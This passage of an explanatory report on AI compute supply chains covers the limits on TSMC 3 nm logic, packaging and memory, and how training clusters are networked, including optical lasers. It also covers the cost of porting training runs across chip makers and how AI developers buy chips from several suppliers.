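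Logic is a tighter constraint than in 2025 because the newest AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3 nm process, which has a smaller supply than the combined 3 to 5 nm supply in the example. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, reports that 3 nm production had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026. This is about 30 per cent more than Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, but it still did not meet demand. The four designers used roughly 380,000 logic wafers in 2025, about a tenth of the 3 to 5 nm supply. The same number of chips at the same size would take 18 per cent of a year's 3 nm output at the June rate, and twice as many would take 36 per cent. As this share grows, AI chip designers have less capacity left to win from phone makers.

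TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei described plans to expand 3 nm capacity with three more factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and by converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Converting equipment adds 3 nm wafers but reduces the supply of 5 nm wafers, which Blackwell chips still need. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) found that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it and Amazon gaining a larger 3 nm allocation.

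The bottleneck can also differ between designers. Bajarin estimates that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's output. A smaller designer may have memory under contract but still lack packaging. An assessor can't identify that designer's bottleneck from industry-wide estimates and has to find out what the designer has reserved.

Suppliers also take each other's limits into account. TSMC considers memory shortages, packaging limits and the electricity available to data centres when it plans new factories, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. Logic wafers are of little use to customers who cannot get memory for their chips or power to run them.

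### When price is the danger and when absence is

Under Akimitsu's rule, an input's price matters in proportion to its share of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of AI chip component costs in the last quarter of 2025, packaging 15 per cent, logic 13 per cent and other parts about 10 per cent. A 20 per cent increase in the price of CoWoS packaging would therefore add only 3 per cent to component costs, while the same increase for memory would add nearly 13 per cent.

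The CoWoS increase would add $220 to the cost of a B200. If the chip costs $6,400 to make and Nvidia's gross margin on it is about 80 per cent, it sells for around $32,000. Nvidia could easily pay the extra $220, but without the packaging step, which costs $1,100, it would have no chip to sell. The main risk with packaging and logic is therefore that they become unavailable.

The price of memory is also a risk. At HBM's current share of component costs, a doubling of its price would raise those costs by 63 per cent. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for fiscal 2026 includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion for the same reason.

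Memory accounts for 45 per cent of the B200's production cost but only 9 per cent of its estimated selling price. Nvidia can therefore absorb a rise in memory prices that would wipe out the profit of a designer with thin margins.

The rule also uses today's prices, which can change quickly when an input runs short. If memory is the only part Nvidia lacks, another $2,900 worth lets it sell one more chip at a gross profit of about $25,600. Nvidia could pay almost ten times the current price for that memory and still cover the cost of the chip's parts. This helps explain SK hynix's profits and why large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even the EUV machines in them.

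## How chips are networked, and who sells the equipment

Two networks connect the chips in a training cluster, and they often come from different suppliers. The scale-up network connects a group of chips tightly enough for them to share the work on a single layer of a model. The scale-out network connects these groups to one another.

Nvidia's scale-up link, NVLink, connects 72 GPUs in one rack, and AMD's new Helios rack connects 72 of its MI455X accelerators. Google's inter-chip interconnect connects thousands of TPUs, and Amazon's NeuronLink connects Trainium chips. For scale-out, buyers choose between InfiniBand and Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks. Many companies sell Ethernet equipment, but in practice only Nvidia sells InfiniBand.

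The scale-up network is much faster. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover* (2026) reports that Helios has a total bandwidth, counting both directions, of up to 260 terabytes (TB) a second inside the rack and 43 TB a second to the outside. Each chip can send about 1.8 TB a second to the others in its rack and 0.3 TB a second beyond it.

### How much data the chips exchange

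In each step of training a model with a trillion weights, every copy of the model produces a gradient, a list of numbers for how each weight should change. At two bytes per number, the gradient takes up 2 TB. The copies have to add up their gradients before the next step.

A common way to do this is a ring all-reduce. The N copies form a ring, and each splits its gradient into N pieces. Each copy passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum, until each copy holds the complete total for one piece. The totals then travel round the ring until every copy has all of them. Each copy sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is 3.5 TB for eight copies and almost 4 TB for a hundred.

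A network link of 400 gigabits a second carries 50 gigabytes (GB) a second, so sending 4 TB takes 80 seconds. If engineers split each copy over 1,000 chips with a link each, every chip holds 2 GB of the gradient and sends 4 GB, which takes 0.08 seconds. The total traffic is the same, but a thousand links carry it at once. Congestion slows real networks, although chips can send part of the gradient while they are still calculating the rest.

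Splitting a model across chips creates additional traffic, which the scale-up network carries. Suppose the trillion-weight model has 128 layers and eight chips share each layer. They process 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the layer produces 25,600 numbers for each token, or 210 megabytes in total. The eight chips usually have to combine results of this size four times per layer in each step, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back. Each chip therefore sends about 1.5 gigabytes per layer in each step.

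Over a 50 GB/s link, this exchange takes 29 milliseconds. If each chip does a thousand trillion operations a second, the layer's arithmetic takes 24 milliseconds, so the chips would spend more than half their time waiting. Over a Helios scale-up link, the exchange takes less than a millisecond. A cluster without a scale-up network could still train a model, but much more slowly.

### Scale-up links and the attempts to open them

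Designers build the circuits for scale-up links into the chip, so a buyer who chooses a chip also chooses its link. With NVLink, the buyer also has to use Nvidia's switches. Mynavi News' *Instinct MI455Xを束ねるラックスケールAI基盤「AMD Helios」を読み解く* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to develop its own switch because NVLink is proprietary. NVLink dominates scale-up networks today, according to *AI Back-end Switch Sales to Approach $1 Trillion* (2026) by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group.

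The main attempt at an open alternative is UALink, a standard from an industry group that includes AMD. The group published the first full version in April 2025 and a second, based on different circuitry, that July. AMD's first Helios racks send UALink messages over Ethernet instead of using UALink switches, probably because the switches were not finished and AMD's customers had not approved them, as Tom's Hardware suggested in June 2026. Analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *AMD Helios 啟動量產 智邦、貿聯、台燿迎新商機* (2026) say each rack has six switch units, each with two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips.

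This choice let AMD use switch chips, cables and other parts that large buyers had already tested. But Ethernet switches add more delay than a switch designed for scale-up, which could slow training when all 72 chips work on one job. Mynavi News and Tom's Hardware both expect this, based on how Ethernet works rather than on tests of a Helios rack. AMD's way of sending UALink over Ethernet also had no published specification in August 2026, so another company could not easily build a compatible chip.

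AMD announced full production of Helios in July. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft among the companies that are deploying the rack or have promised to. In early December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE's version as planned for 2026, despite its headline. HPE's switch comes from its Juniper business, which designed it with Broadcom.

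A second initiative, Ethernet for Scale-Up Networks (ESUN), aims to make Ethernet suitable for these links. In October 2026 Arista Networks' *Arista Announces Rack-Scale Architectures for Scale-Up and Scale-Out AI Fabrics* presented ESUN designs for up to 144 accelerators in one rack and 1,024 across several racks. This was a product announcement and gives little information about deliveries. Dell'Oro Group expects Ethernet to become the leading scale-up technology by the end of the decade. That would give buyers of AMD's and other companies' accelerators a wider choice of switches, but today's Nvidia GPUs could not use those switches in place of NVLink.

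### Scale-out switches and network cards

Buyers have more choice in scale-out networks. Ethernet made up about two-thirds of switch sales for these networks in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). In *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026), the firm attributes Ethernet's growth partly to buyers who want several suppliers, and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the companies adopting it. But InfiniBand sales also more than tripled in the first quarter, and Dell'Oro Group believes this was largely because owners upgraded existing clusters.

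Celestica sold the most Ethernet switches for AI clusters in that quarter, closely followed by Nvidia, with Arista third and Cisco fourth. IDC, another market research firm, ranks Nvidia first, but it counts all Ethernet switches in data centres. Nvidia had 21.5 per cent of that broader market, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier (Financial Express, *Why Nvidia’s biggest AI win this year*), and Arista had 20.7 per cent (Maier, 2026, *NVIDIA-Aktie im Blick*).

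Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that Nvidia's Ethernet business is larger than all its competitors' combined. IDC's figures do not support this for switches, although Huang may have included the network cards and cables that Nvidia sells with them. An IDC analyst attributes Nvidia's rise to selling GPUs and networking equipment as a package. Buyers of Nvidia GPUs can use another company's Ethernet switches, but many choose the package because it is quicker to install.

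Switch sellers are less independent than their ranking suggests, because several rely on Broadcom. Celestica builds switches around Broadcom's chips, HPE designed its Helios switch with Broadcom, and Arista also relies heavily on Broadcom. Broadcom's president says that almost every large cloud company building AI clusters uses Tomahawk 6, according to Asianet Newsable's *CLS Stock Jumps 12% As Broadcom AI Call Sparks Switch Rally*. This is a seller's claim, but it is consistent with the list of products that use the chip. Broadcom has also promised to supply network components for Google's next AI racks until 2031, according to 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子*. Nvidia, Cisco and Marvell design their own switch chips. Broadcom and Nvidia also both depend on TSMC to manufacture their leading switch chips.

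A network card connects each server or accelerator to the scale-out network. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom sell fast cards. A Helios buyer can use AMD's card or Broadcom's Thor Ultra, according to the analysts quoted by 聯合新聞網. AMD's card follows the specification of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI and supercomputing.

### Optical modules and the lasers inside them

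Copper cables carry fast signals only over short distances. Helios uses copper throughout the rack, but most links between racks need optical fibre, with a module at each end that converts electrical signals into light and back. TrendForce forecast that suppliers would ship almost 63 million modules running at 800 gigabits a second or more in 2026, up from 24 million in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Дефицит добрался и до лазеров*.

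The two largest module makers, InnoLight and Eoptolink, are Chinese, as are seven of the top ten in the research firm LightCounting's ranking. 李 (2026), in *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？*, describes the Chinese makers' dependence on foreign parts. Their signal-processing chips come mainly from Marvell and Broadcom, and their most advanced lasers from companies such as Coherent and Lumentum. In 2026, the United States was reportedly considering a ban on new Chinese modules. The research firm Counterpoint believes that Lumentum and Coherent could not fill the gap if the Chinese makers withdrew, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初*.

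Modules for longer links use one of two kinds of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) produces the light and imprints the data on it in a single chip. It is hard to make, and only a few companies make it, including Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Broadcom. Nvidia reserved so much of their output that by December 2025 other buyers faced waits until 2027 or later. A continuous-wave laser only produces the light, and a separate silicon chip adds the data. More suppliers can make this simpler type, so cloud companies turned to it, but it has also become scarce.

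Both types are made of layers grown on indium phosphide, because silicon can guide light but cannot produce it efficiently. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* reports that Sumitomo Electric and AXT make almost 80 per cent of the world's indium phosphide wafers, and JX Advanced Metals makes about 10 per cent. The concentration index is about 3,300 even if the two leaders are equal in size. AXT, an American company, makes most of its wafers in China and needs a government licence to export them. China also produces about 70 per cent of refined indium.

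Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in July 2026 that shipments were more than 30 per cent below demand. In October he said that the company had sold all its output until early 2029 and that new capacity takes three to five years to build, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Like SK hynix, Lumentum benefits when investors expect a long shortage. LightCounting forecast in April that the module shortage would ease by the end of 2026, and Coherent doubled its indium phosphide capacity a quarter early by moving to larger wafers, according to 莊's *光通訊成AI新瓶頸*. But the gap at Lumentum widened after LightCounting's forecast, and large cloud companies have agreed to share the cost of new factories, which suggests they don't expect the shortage to end within months.

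Co-packaged optics, a newer design, moves the conversion between electricity and light from a separate module into the package of the switch chip. It saves power, and Nvidia says its version needs only a quarter as many lasers per connection. The remaining lasers have to be more powerful. Buyers lose some choice because the optics come with the switch. Celestica's new co-packaged switch, built around a Broadcom chip, still keeps the lasers in separate modules that technicians can replace.

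### Which missing part would stop training

The table shows how much choice the owner of a cluster has for each part of the network.

| Part | Main suppliers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up link | The designer of the AI chip | None once the buyer has chosen the chip |
| Scale-up switch | Nvidia for NVLink; Broadcom chips in Helios | None for NVLink; potentially several makers for Ethernet |
| InfiniBand switch | Nvidia | None, except to change to Ethernet |
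| Ethernet scale-out switch | Celestica, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco | Several sellers, but many use Broadcom chips |
| Network card | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Usually several |
| Optical module | InnoLight, Eoptolink, Coherent | Several, mostly Chinese |
| Laser | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo, Broadcom | Few, with little spare output |

An assessor can test whether a part is critical by supposing that its supplier withholds it and working out how many finished chips could still train together. The part is critical if that number falls far below what the training run needs and the buyer cannot get an approved substitute in time.

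If a Helios owner had no optical modules or lasers, each rack of 72 chips would have to work alone. A run that needs 72,000 chips for 60 days would take a single rack 164 years at the same efficiency. A partial shortage does much less harm. One rack has 31 TB of high-bandwidth memory, enough to train a copy of the trillion-weight model. The rack could send 4 TB of gradient data in about 0.19 seconds with all its outside links, 0.37 seconds with half of them, and 80 seconds with a single 400-gigabit link. An owner who is short of modules can therefore start with fewer links per rack, or have the racks exchange gradients less often.

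New Helios racks depend on Broadcom's switch chips for the connections inside the rack. The owner could buy scale-out switches based on Nvidia's or Cisco's chips, but AMD would have to redesign and test the scale-up switch to use another maker's chip. Nvidia's racks depend just as much on the NVLink switch. This adds little risk before delivery, because Nvidia could withhold the GPUs anyway, but after delivery the owner also depends on Nvidia for replacement switches.

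If a supplier stops deliveries, a cluster already in operation keeps running on installed parts and spares until too many have failed. The test therefore applies mainly to new clusters and extensions.

Lasers are the part whose shortage is most likely to affect several chip families at once. A developer with separate Nvidia and AMD clusters has two suppliers of scale-up links, but both clusters need indium phosphide lasers to connect their racks. If China refused AXT's export licences, laser makers would have to turn mainly to Sumitomo Electric for indium phosphide wafers.

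## What it takes to move a training run to another maker's chips

A second chip family protects a developer only if the developer's training software runs on it. Engineers call moving software to different hardware a port. The code that describes the model needs few changes. Most of the work is in the software layers beneath it, which chip makers write for their own hardware, and in checking that training produces an equally good model.

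### The software between the model and the chip

Engineers usually describe a model in PyTorch or JAX, two open-source programming libraries. A training framework such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits the model across many chips. Each operation runs as one or more kernels, which are small programs on the chip. A compiler such as XLA or Triton can generate kernels, but engineers often write the most time-consuming ones by hand. A communication library carries out exchanges between chips, such as the all-reduce. At the lowest level, a runtime and a driver start the kernels and manage the chip's memory.

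| Layer | Examples | What carries over | What engineers must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | Almost everything | Calls to functions that only one maker's chips support |
| Training framework | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | The general design | How the framework splits the model |
| Compiler | XLA, Triton | The source code, if the compiler supports the new chip | Settings tuned for the old chip |
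| Kernels and maths libraries | CUDA C++ (Nvidia), HIP (AMD), Pallas (Google), Ascend C (Huawei) | The algorithm | Most of the code |
| Communication library | NCCL (Nvidia), RCCL (AMD), HCCL (Huawei) | The types of exchange | Message sizes and the grouping of chips |
| Runtime and driver | Parts of CUDA, ROCm, Neuron and CANN | Nothing | Everything, but the chip maker supplies it |

CUDA, ROCm, Neuron and CANN are the software packages of Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, and each covers most of the lower layers.

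Some moves require more code changes than others. AMD modelled its programming interface, HIP, on Nvidia's CUDA, and a tool called HIPIFY translates much CUDA code automatically. The translated code may still run slowly, because Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre chips run them in groups of 64. Moving to Google's TPUs takes larger changes. Their compiler, XLA, compiles programs in advance and works best when the size of every array is fixed. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The number of tokens per expert keeps changing, so engineers have to restructure the code, for example by padding each expert's share to a fixed size.

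*MindVL* (2025) pairs each component of Huawei's CANN with a counterpart in CUDA. But frameworks written for CUDA could not use Huawei's Ascend chips directly, and simple adaptations were costly and slow, so the MindVL developers built their own framework.

### Getting the model to run and matching its results

The first task is to make the program run. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion weights, on five types of accelerator. Some platforms lacked operations that such models need, or carried them out differently. These operations included multiplying many small matrices at once, sorting tokens by expert, and sending data from every chip to every other. A missing operation is easy to find because it stops the program, but a wrong result is much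 harder to find because the program keeps running.

Even two correct programs give different results on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the total. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran the same 8-billion-weight model on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. Fewer than one in ten of the model's scores for possible next tokens matched to the last bit on the two chips.

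To find out why two makers' chips gave different results, researchers multiplied the same matrices on both in three ways. More than 90 per cent of the results differed with the makers' own libraries, and the same happened with a Triton kernel that processed blocks of numbers in a fixed order. When the chips added one number at a time, every result matched. The difference therefore arises inside the chips' matrix instructions, which ordinary software settings do not control. Training without those instructions would be far too slow. An inspector who replays part of a run on another make of chip has to allow for the same differences.

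Higher precision helps only in some models. In the 8-billion-weight model, 32-bit arithmetic cut the squared error in the scores by 43 per cent but took three times as long. Using it everywhere except in the largest blocks kept 94 per cent of that gain at 1.3 times the original running time. In a mixture-of-experts model, 32-bit arithmetic increased the error in the scores and changed which experts the model used.

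Engineers aim for similar training behavior on both chips rather than identical numbers, so they compare the loss, which measures the model's error, as training proceeds. Zeng and colleagues first tested each basic operation separately. Every test passed, but the loss still followed a different course when they moved the training. They then compared the whole forward calculation module by module and found that the frameworks differed in how they split matrices between chips and how they computed the term that keeps the experts evenly used. Once the forward calculation matched, they could trace errors in the gradients, particularly in the router that assigns tokens to experts.

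Ling-Plus's scores on two types of accelerator were within one point of each other on 18 of 22 benchmarks. The largest gap, 6.7 points on a mathematics competition, amounts to two of its 30 problems. But it is unclear whether the labels show where each version was trained or only where it ran. In *Every Activation Boosted*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence from a later model in the same series, for which the difference in loss between Nvidia's Hopper chips and others averaged less than a thousandth. They do not name the other chips, which could include older ones from Nvidia.

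### Restoring speed and reliability

A port that gives good results may still leave most of the new chip's computing capacity unused. Engineers measure this with model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) raised utilisation from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000, so each chip did almost 1.6 times as much useful work. The team simulated about 10,000 combinations of model dimensions and chose one with wide layers, because Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and links. It also rewrote the exchange of data between the model's experts so that the chips could calculate while they communicated.

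Some of this work would be necessary even if the developer stayed with Nvidia, because a large new model needs months of tuning on familiar hardware too. Li and colleagues raised utilisation from 16.9 to 31.4 per cent on Nvidia's Hopper chips while training a model with a trillion weights. The percentages can't be used to judge which chip is better, because the models, number formats and theoretical speeds differ.

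Links between chips inside a server can also force changes. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes how the AI company Zyphra's model ZAYA1 was trained on AMD's MI300X. Each chip has a separate link of 64 gigabytes a second to each of the seven others in its server. Two chips working together can use only one link, while each chip gets 448 gigabytes a second when all eight work together. Nvidia's switch lets even two chips communicate at full speed. The ZAYA1 team therefore started with the rule that work should be split among all eight chips or not split at all, although it later split longer texts between two chips. It also wrote its own HIP kernels, searched for the matrix sizes that ran fastest and chose the model's dimensions to suit.

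Reliability comes last because many faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. A sudden jump in the loss can come from unusual training data, an unstable model or a defective chip, and engineers need monitoring tools for the new chip to tell these apart. They also need to save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state, so they can restart after a failure. Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes and cut the time each save took from 269 seconds to 30.

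Google has gone furthest in running large training jobs on chips other than Nvidia's. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training across several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre. When some chips failed, the run continued on the rest after a pause of tens of seconds, instead of waiting more than ten minutes for replacements.

### Why training is harder to move than serving

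Serving a finished model requires only the forward calculation. Training also requires the backward calculation and the optimiser, which updates the weights, and engineers have to port and check the kernels for both. With a common optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting working data, compared with 2 for serving at 16-bit precision. A trillion-weight model needs about 16 terabytes for training and 2 for serving, so engineers have to split it over many more chips for training.

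Serving is also easier to test, because engineers can compare the model's answers on the new chips with its answers on the old ones. A new training run has no finished result to compare with, unless the developer pays to train the model twice. A failed chip can stop an entire training run, whereas if a serving computer fails, others take over its requests. An error in training also changes the weights and so affects every later step, while an error in serving affects only the answer being produced.

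Fuadi and colleagues found that even small differences carry over into training. They trained two copies of a small model to imitate a larger model, which ran on Nvidia chips for one copy and AMD chips for the other. Everything else was the same, but the copies gave different answers to 431 questions on a standard knowledge test. This does not mean that either copy was worse.

Even serving a model on several makes of chip is hard. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and in September 2025 it published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers. A wrong setting on TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. A hidden bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs sometimes excluded the most likely next token, after parts of the calculation had used different precision. The third fault sent requests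 to the wrong servers and was unrelated to the make of chip. All three concerned serving, so they are not evidence that Anthropic had trouble training on TPUs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports missing operations, numerical faults and fragile ways of splitting a model when serving on Huawei's Ascend.

Other differences between providers can look like hardware effects. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the same model, GLM-4.6, scored between roughly 0 and 85 per cent depending on which company served it. A score near zero suggests a broken set-up. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because even the changes in precision that Fuadi and colleagues tested moved accuracy by less than a point.

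### Why it is easier to switch between runs

A developer that changes chips between training runs can port its software while the old chips finish the current model. It can also design the next model for the new chips, as Huawei and Zyphra did. A developer that changes chips partway through a run has to keep the number and width of the model's layers, even if they suit the new chips badly.

The number format may not carry over either. Of the five accelerators Ant Group used, only two supported 8-bit arithmetic, so a run that relied on it would have needed a different format on the other three. The 8-billion-weight model in the Nvidia and AMD comparison produced internal values of about 120,000 in the 16-bit format BF16. The largest number in FP16, another 16-bit format, is 65,504, so the model failed when the researchers switched to FP16.

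Engineers also have to move the whole training state: the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training data. Checkpoints are often laid out according to how the old cluster split the model, so engineers have to rearrange them for the new one. In the comparison of Hopper with other chips, the loss rose during the first 1,000 steps because the training data had changed and the optimiser's state had not been loaded. Such a rise can easily hide a fault in the port.

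A developer that wants to be able to switch suppliers halfway through a run has to prepare its software for the second maker's chips before an emergency arises, and test it on them regularly.

### Who has trained on other chips

| Model | Training chips | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Google TPU | Google |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Amazon Trainium and Nvidia | Ríos and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
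| ZAYA1 | AMD MI300X | Anthony and colleagues, of Zyphra, IBM and AMD |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei Ascend | Huawei's Pangu Team |
| Ling-Plus | Five types, not named | Zeng and colleagues, of Ant Group |
| DeepSeek V4 | Nvidia and Huawei, reportedly | Reports cited by Ríos and colleagues |

Gemini is the best evidence that a developer can train a frontier model without Nvidia chips. It shows little about how much work switching takes, because Google itself designed the chips, the compiler and JAX, and released its first TPU for training in 2017. Nova Pro shows that a developer can use two chip families for one model. Its developer may have used both in a single run or used each for separate stages, and the second is much easier.

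ZAYA1 is a more typical port, since Zyphra adapted Megatron-LM to hardware it had not designed. Anthony and colleagues conclude that AMD's platform is ready for competitive large-scale training. Their model is only partial evidence for this, because its 8.3 billion weights fit on a single chip with 192 gigabytes of memory, so Zyphra avoided most of the splitting across chips that a frontier model requires. Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion weights, is a much stronger test of scale, but Huawei makes the chips and reported the results itself.

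DeepSeek's experience suggests that outside customers have found Ascend harder to use. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei engineers on site. It trained the model on Nvidia chips instead and planned to use Ascend for serving. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links and weak software. DeepSeek has since reportedly trained V4 on both makes of chip, but has not confirmed this in its model documentation. If the reports are right, Huawei and DeepSeek solved at least some of the problems within a year.

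### How much developers disclose

Ríos and colleagues tried to identify the hardware used to train the 4,000 models that were, as of early May 2026, the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They used a program to search each model's description, research paper and code for signs of particular chips, and a language model to classify the unclear cases. At least 40 per cent of the models showed no sign of the hardware used. Of the 3,876 models in the final count, 1,581, or 41 per cent, showed signs of Nvidia chips. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose own documentation mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

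The method may overstate Nvidia's share. It treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, but developers often include CUDA code so that others can run a model on those chips, whatever hardware it was trained on. The audit also counts each model once, regardless of how much computation its training took.

Nvidia's lead is even larger in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia at about 91 per cent of mentions of AI chips in papers, based on counts to 1 June and a projection for the rest of 2026. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7 per cent, although Google was making many more of the chips. The largest developers publish little about their best models, so papers mainly show what academics and smaller companies use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say which chips trained which model, and their purchase contracts are a better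 guide than papers to the chips they use.

### Whether AI-written kernels make switching cheap

Language models can now write kernels, which could remove one of the main costs of a port. *KernelEvolve* (2025), from Meta, reports that its system wrote correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip tested and cut development time from weeks to hours. Those kernels were for models that find and rank content for users, not for training large language models. *KForge* (2026) produced working kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple chips. Its best result for a complete language model was for serving on an Nvidia B200, so the technique also makes a developer's existing chips more attractive.

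Results for TPUs differ. In July, *JAXBench* (2026) tested automated methods on 50 tasks. The methods beat the XLA compiler on many tasks but remained slower than expert kernels, partly because the models' training data contained little code in Pallas, Google's kernel language. Giving the models documentation for the chip helped more than using a larger model. Two months later, *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google's system matched kernels that experts had tuned by hand. This is Google's claim about its own system, but the gap with expert kernels may be closing quickly.

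AI-written kernels probably make it easier to fill in missing operations and regain speed, but they help less with matching results. Ant Group's individual operations had passed their tests before the loss diverged, because the faults were in how the frameworks combined them. *JAXBench* leaves training and work across several chips to later versions. A convincing test would be for an AI system to port a large training run that then runs stably for weeks on thousands of chips.

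### When a cheaper chip is worth the port

Let C be the cost of a run on the current chip. Let p be the new chip's price per unit of theoretical speed and r its utilisation, both as fractions of the current chip's, and let E be the cost of the port. The developer saves:

C × (1 − p/r) − E

Ant Group's figures allow a rough estimate of p. Its device D, whose specifications match Nvidia's H100, performs 989 trillion operations a second and costs 27.5 yuan an hour. Device A performs 370 trillion and costs 7 yuan, so its cost per operation is 0.68 times D's, which gives a p of 0.68. A chip with a lower hourly price can still cost more per operation. Device B costs only 4.5 yuan an hour, but it performs 120 trillion operations a second, so it costs 35 per cent more per operation than D.

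Zeng and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on cheaper hardware, a saving of 20 per cent. They do not name the cheaper device, but A is the only one of the five with a lower price per operation than D. If it was A, r was about 0.85.

At these prices, training Ling-Plus on its full 9 trillion tokens would cost 57.2 million yuan on D and 45.7 million on A, a difference of 11.4 million. Developers rarely publish the labour cost of a port, so suppose it takes 20 engineers six months at a million yuan a year each, or 10 million in total. Test runs using 3 per cent of the training budget, the upper limit Li and colleagues give for their own experiments, would add 1.4 million, so the port would use up the entire saving.

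Utilisation matters even more than wages. If r fell to 0.68, the chips would cost as much on device A as on device D. Before tuning, Huawei's run reached only 63 per cent of its later utilisation. The same shortfall on device A would lower r to 0.54 and raise the cost of the chips to 72.6 million yuan, 27 per cent more than on D.

The labour cost depends much less on the size of the run. A run ten times as large would save 114 million yuan on chips, or about 91 million after paying for the same engineering work and proportionally larger tests. A second run on the new chips would also cost less to prepare. Large developers that train often therefore have the most to gain.

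The formula leaves out delay and scarcity. Ant Group ranked device A as the easiest of the five to obtain and D as the second hardest. A developer that cannot get D has to weigh the cost of porting against the wait, and may find porting worthwhile even if the new chips save no money.

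## How AI developers buy from several suppliers, and how to judge the result

A developer whose software runs on several makes of chip still has to obtain the chips. The table compares the main developers' supply arrangements in late 2026.

| Developer | Chip families | How it gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia, AMD | Rents from cloud companies and SpaceX, and leases some chips directly |
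| OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD, its own chip with Broadcom; reported talks on TPUs | Rents from cloud companies and signs supply agreements with chip designers |
| Meta | Nvidia, AMD, its own MTIA chip | Mostly buys chips for its own data centres |
| Google | TPU, plus Nvidia mainly for cloud customers | Designs TPUs and runs them in its own data centres |
| xAI | Nvidia | Buys chips for its own data centres and rents out capacity |

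In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced agreements for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs and Broadcom develops. These were plans for several years ahead, and the one with Nvidia was only a letter of intent. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. Meta got similar terms in February 2026 for another 6 gigawatts. Both customers therefore profit if AMD becomes a serious rival to Nvidia, which gives them a reason to take on the work of porting their software to AMD's chips.

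Google and xAI each depend mainly on one chip family, but Google controls the design of its chips and decides who gets them. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has to rely on Nvidia for both design and allocation.

Anthropic uses the most types of chip, with four. Building the software that assigns jobs among them took "years of significant investment" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic does not disclose how much of its work runs on each type (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, so its supply contracts matter a great deal for training.

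### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

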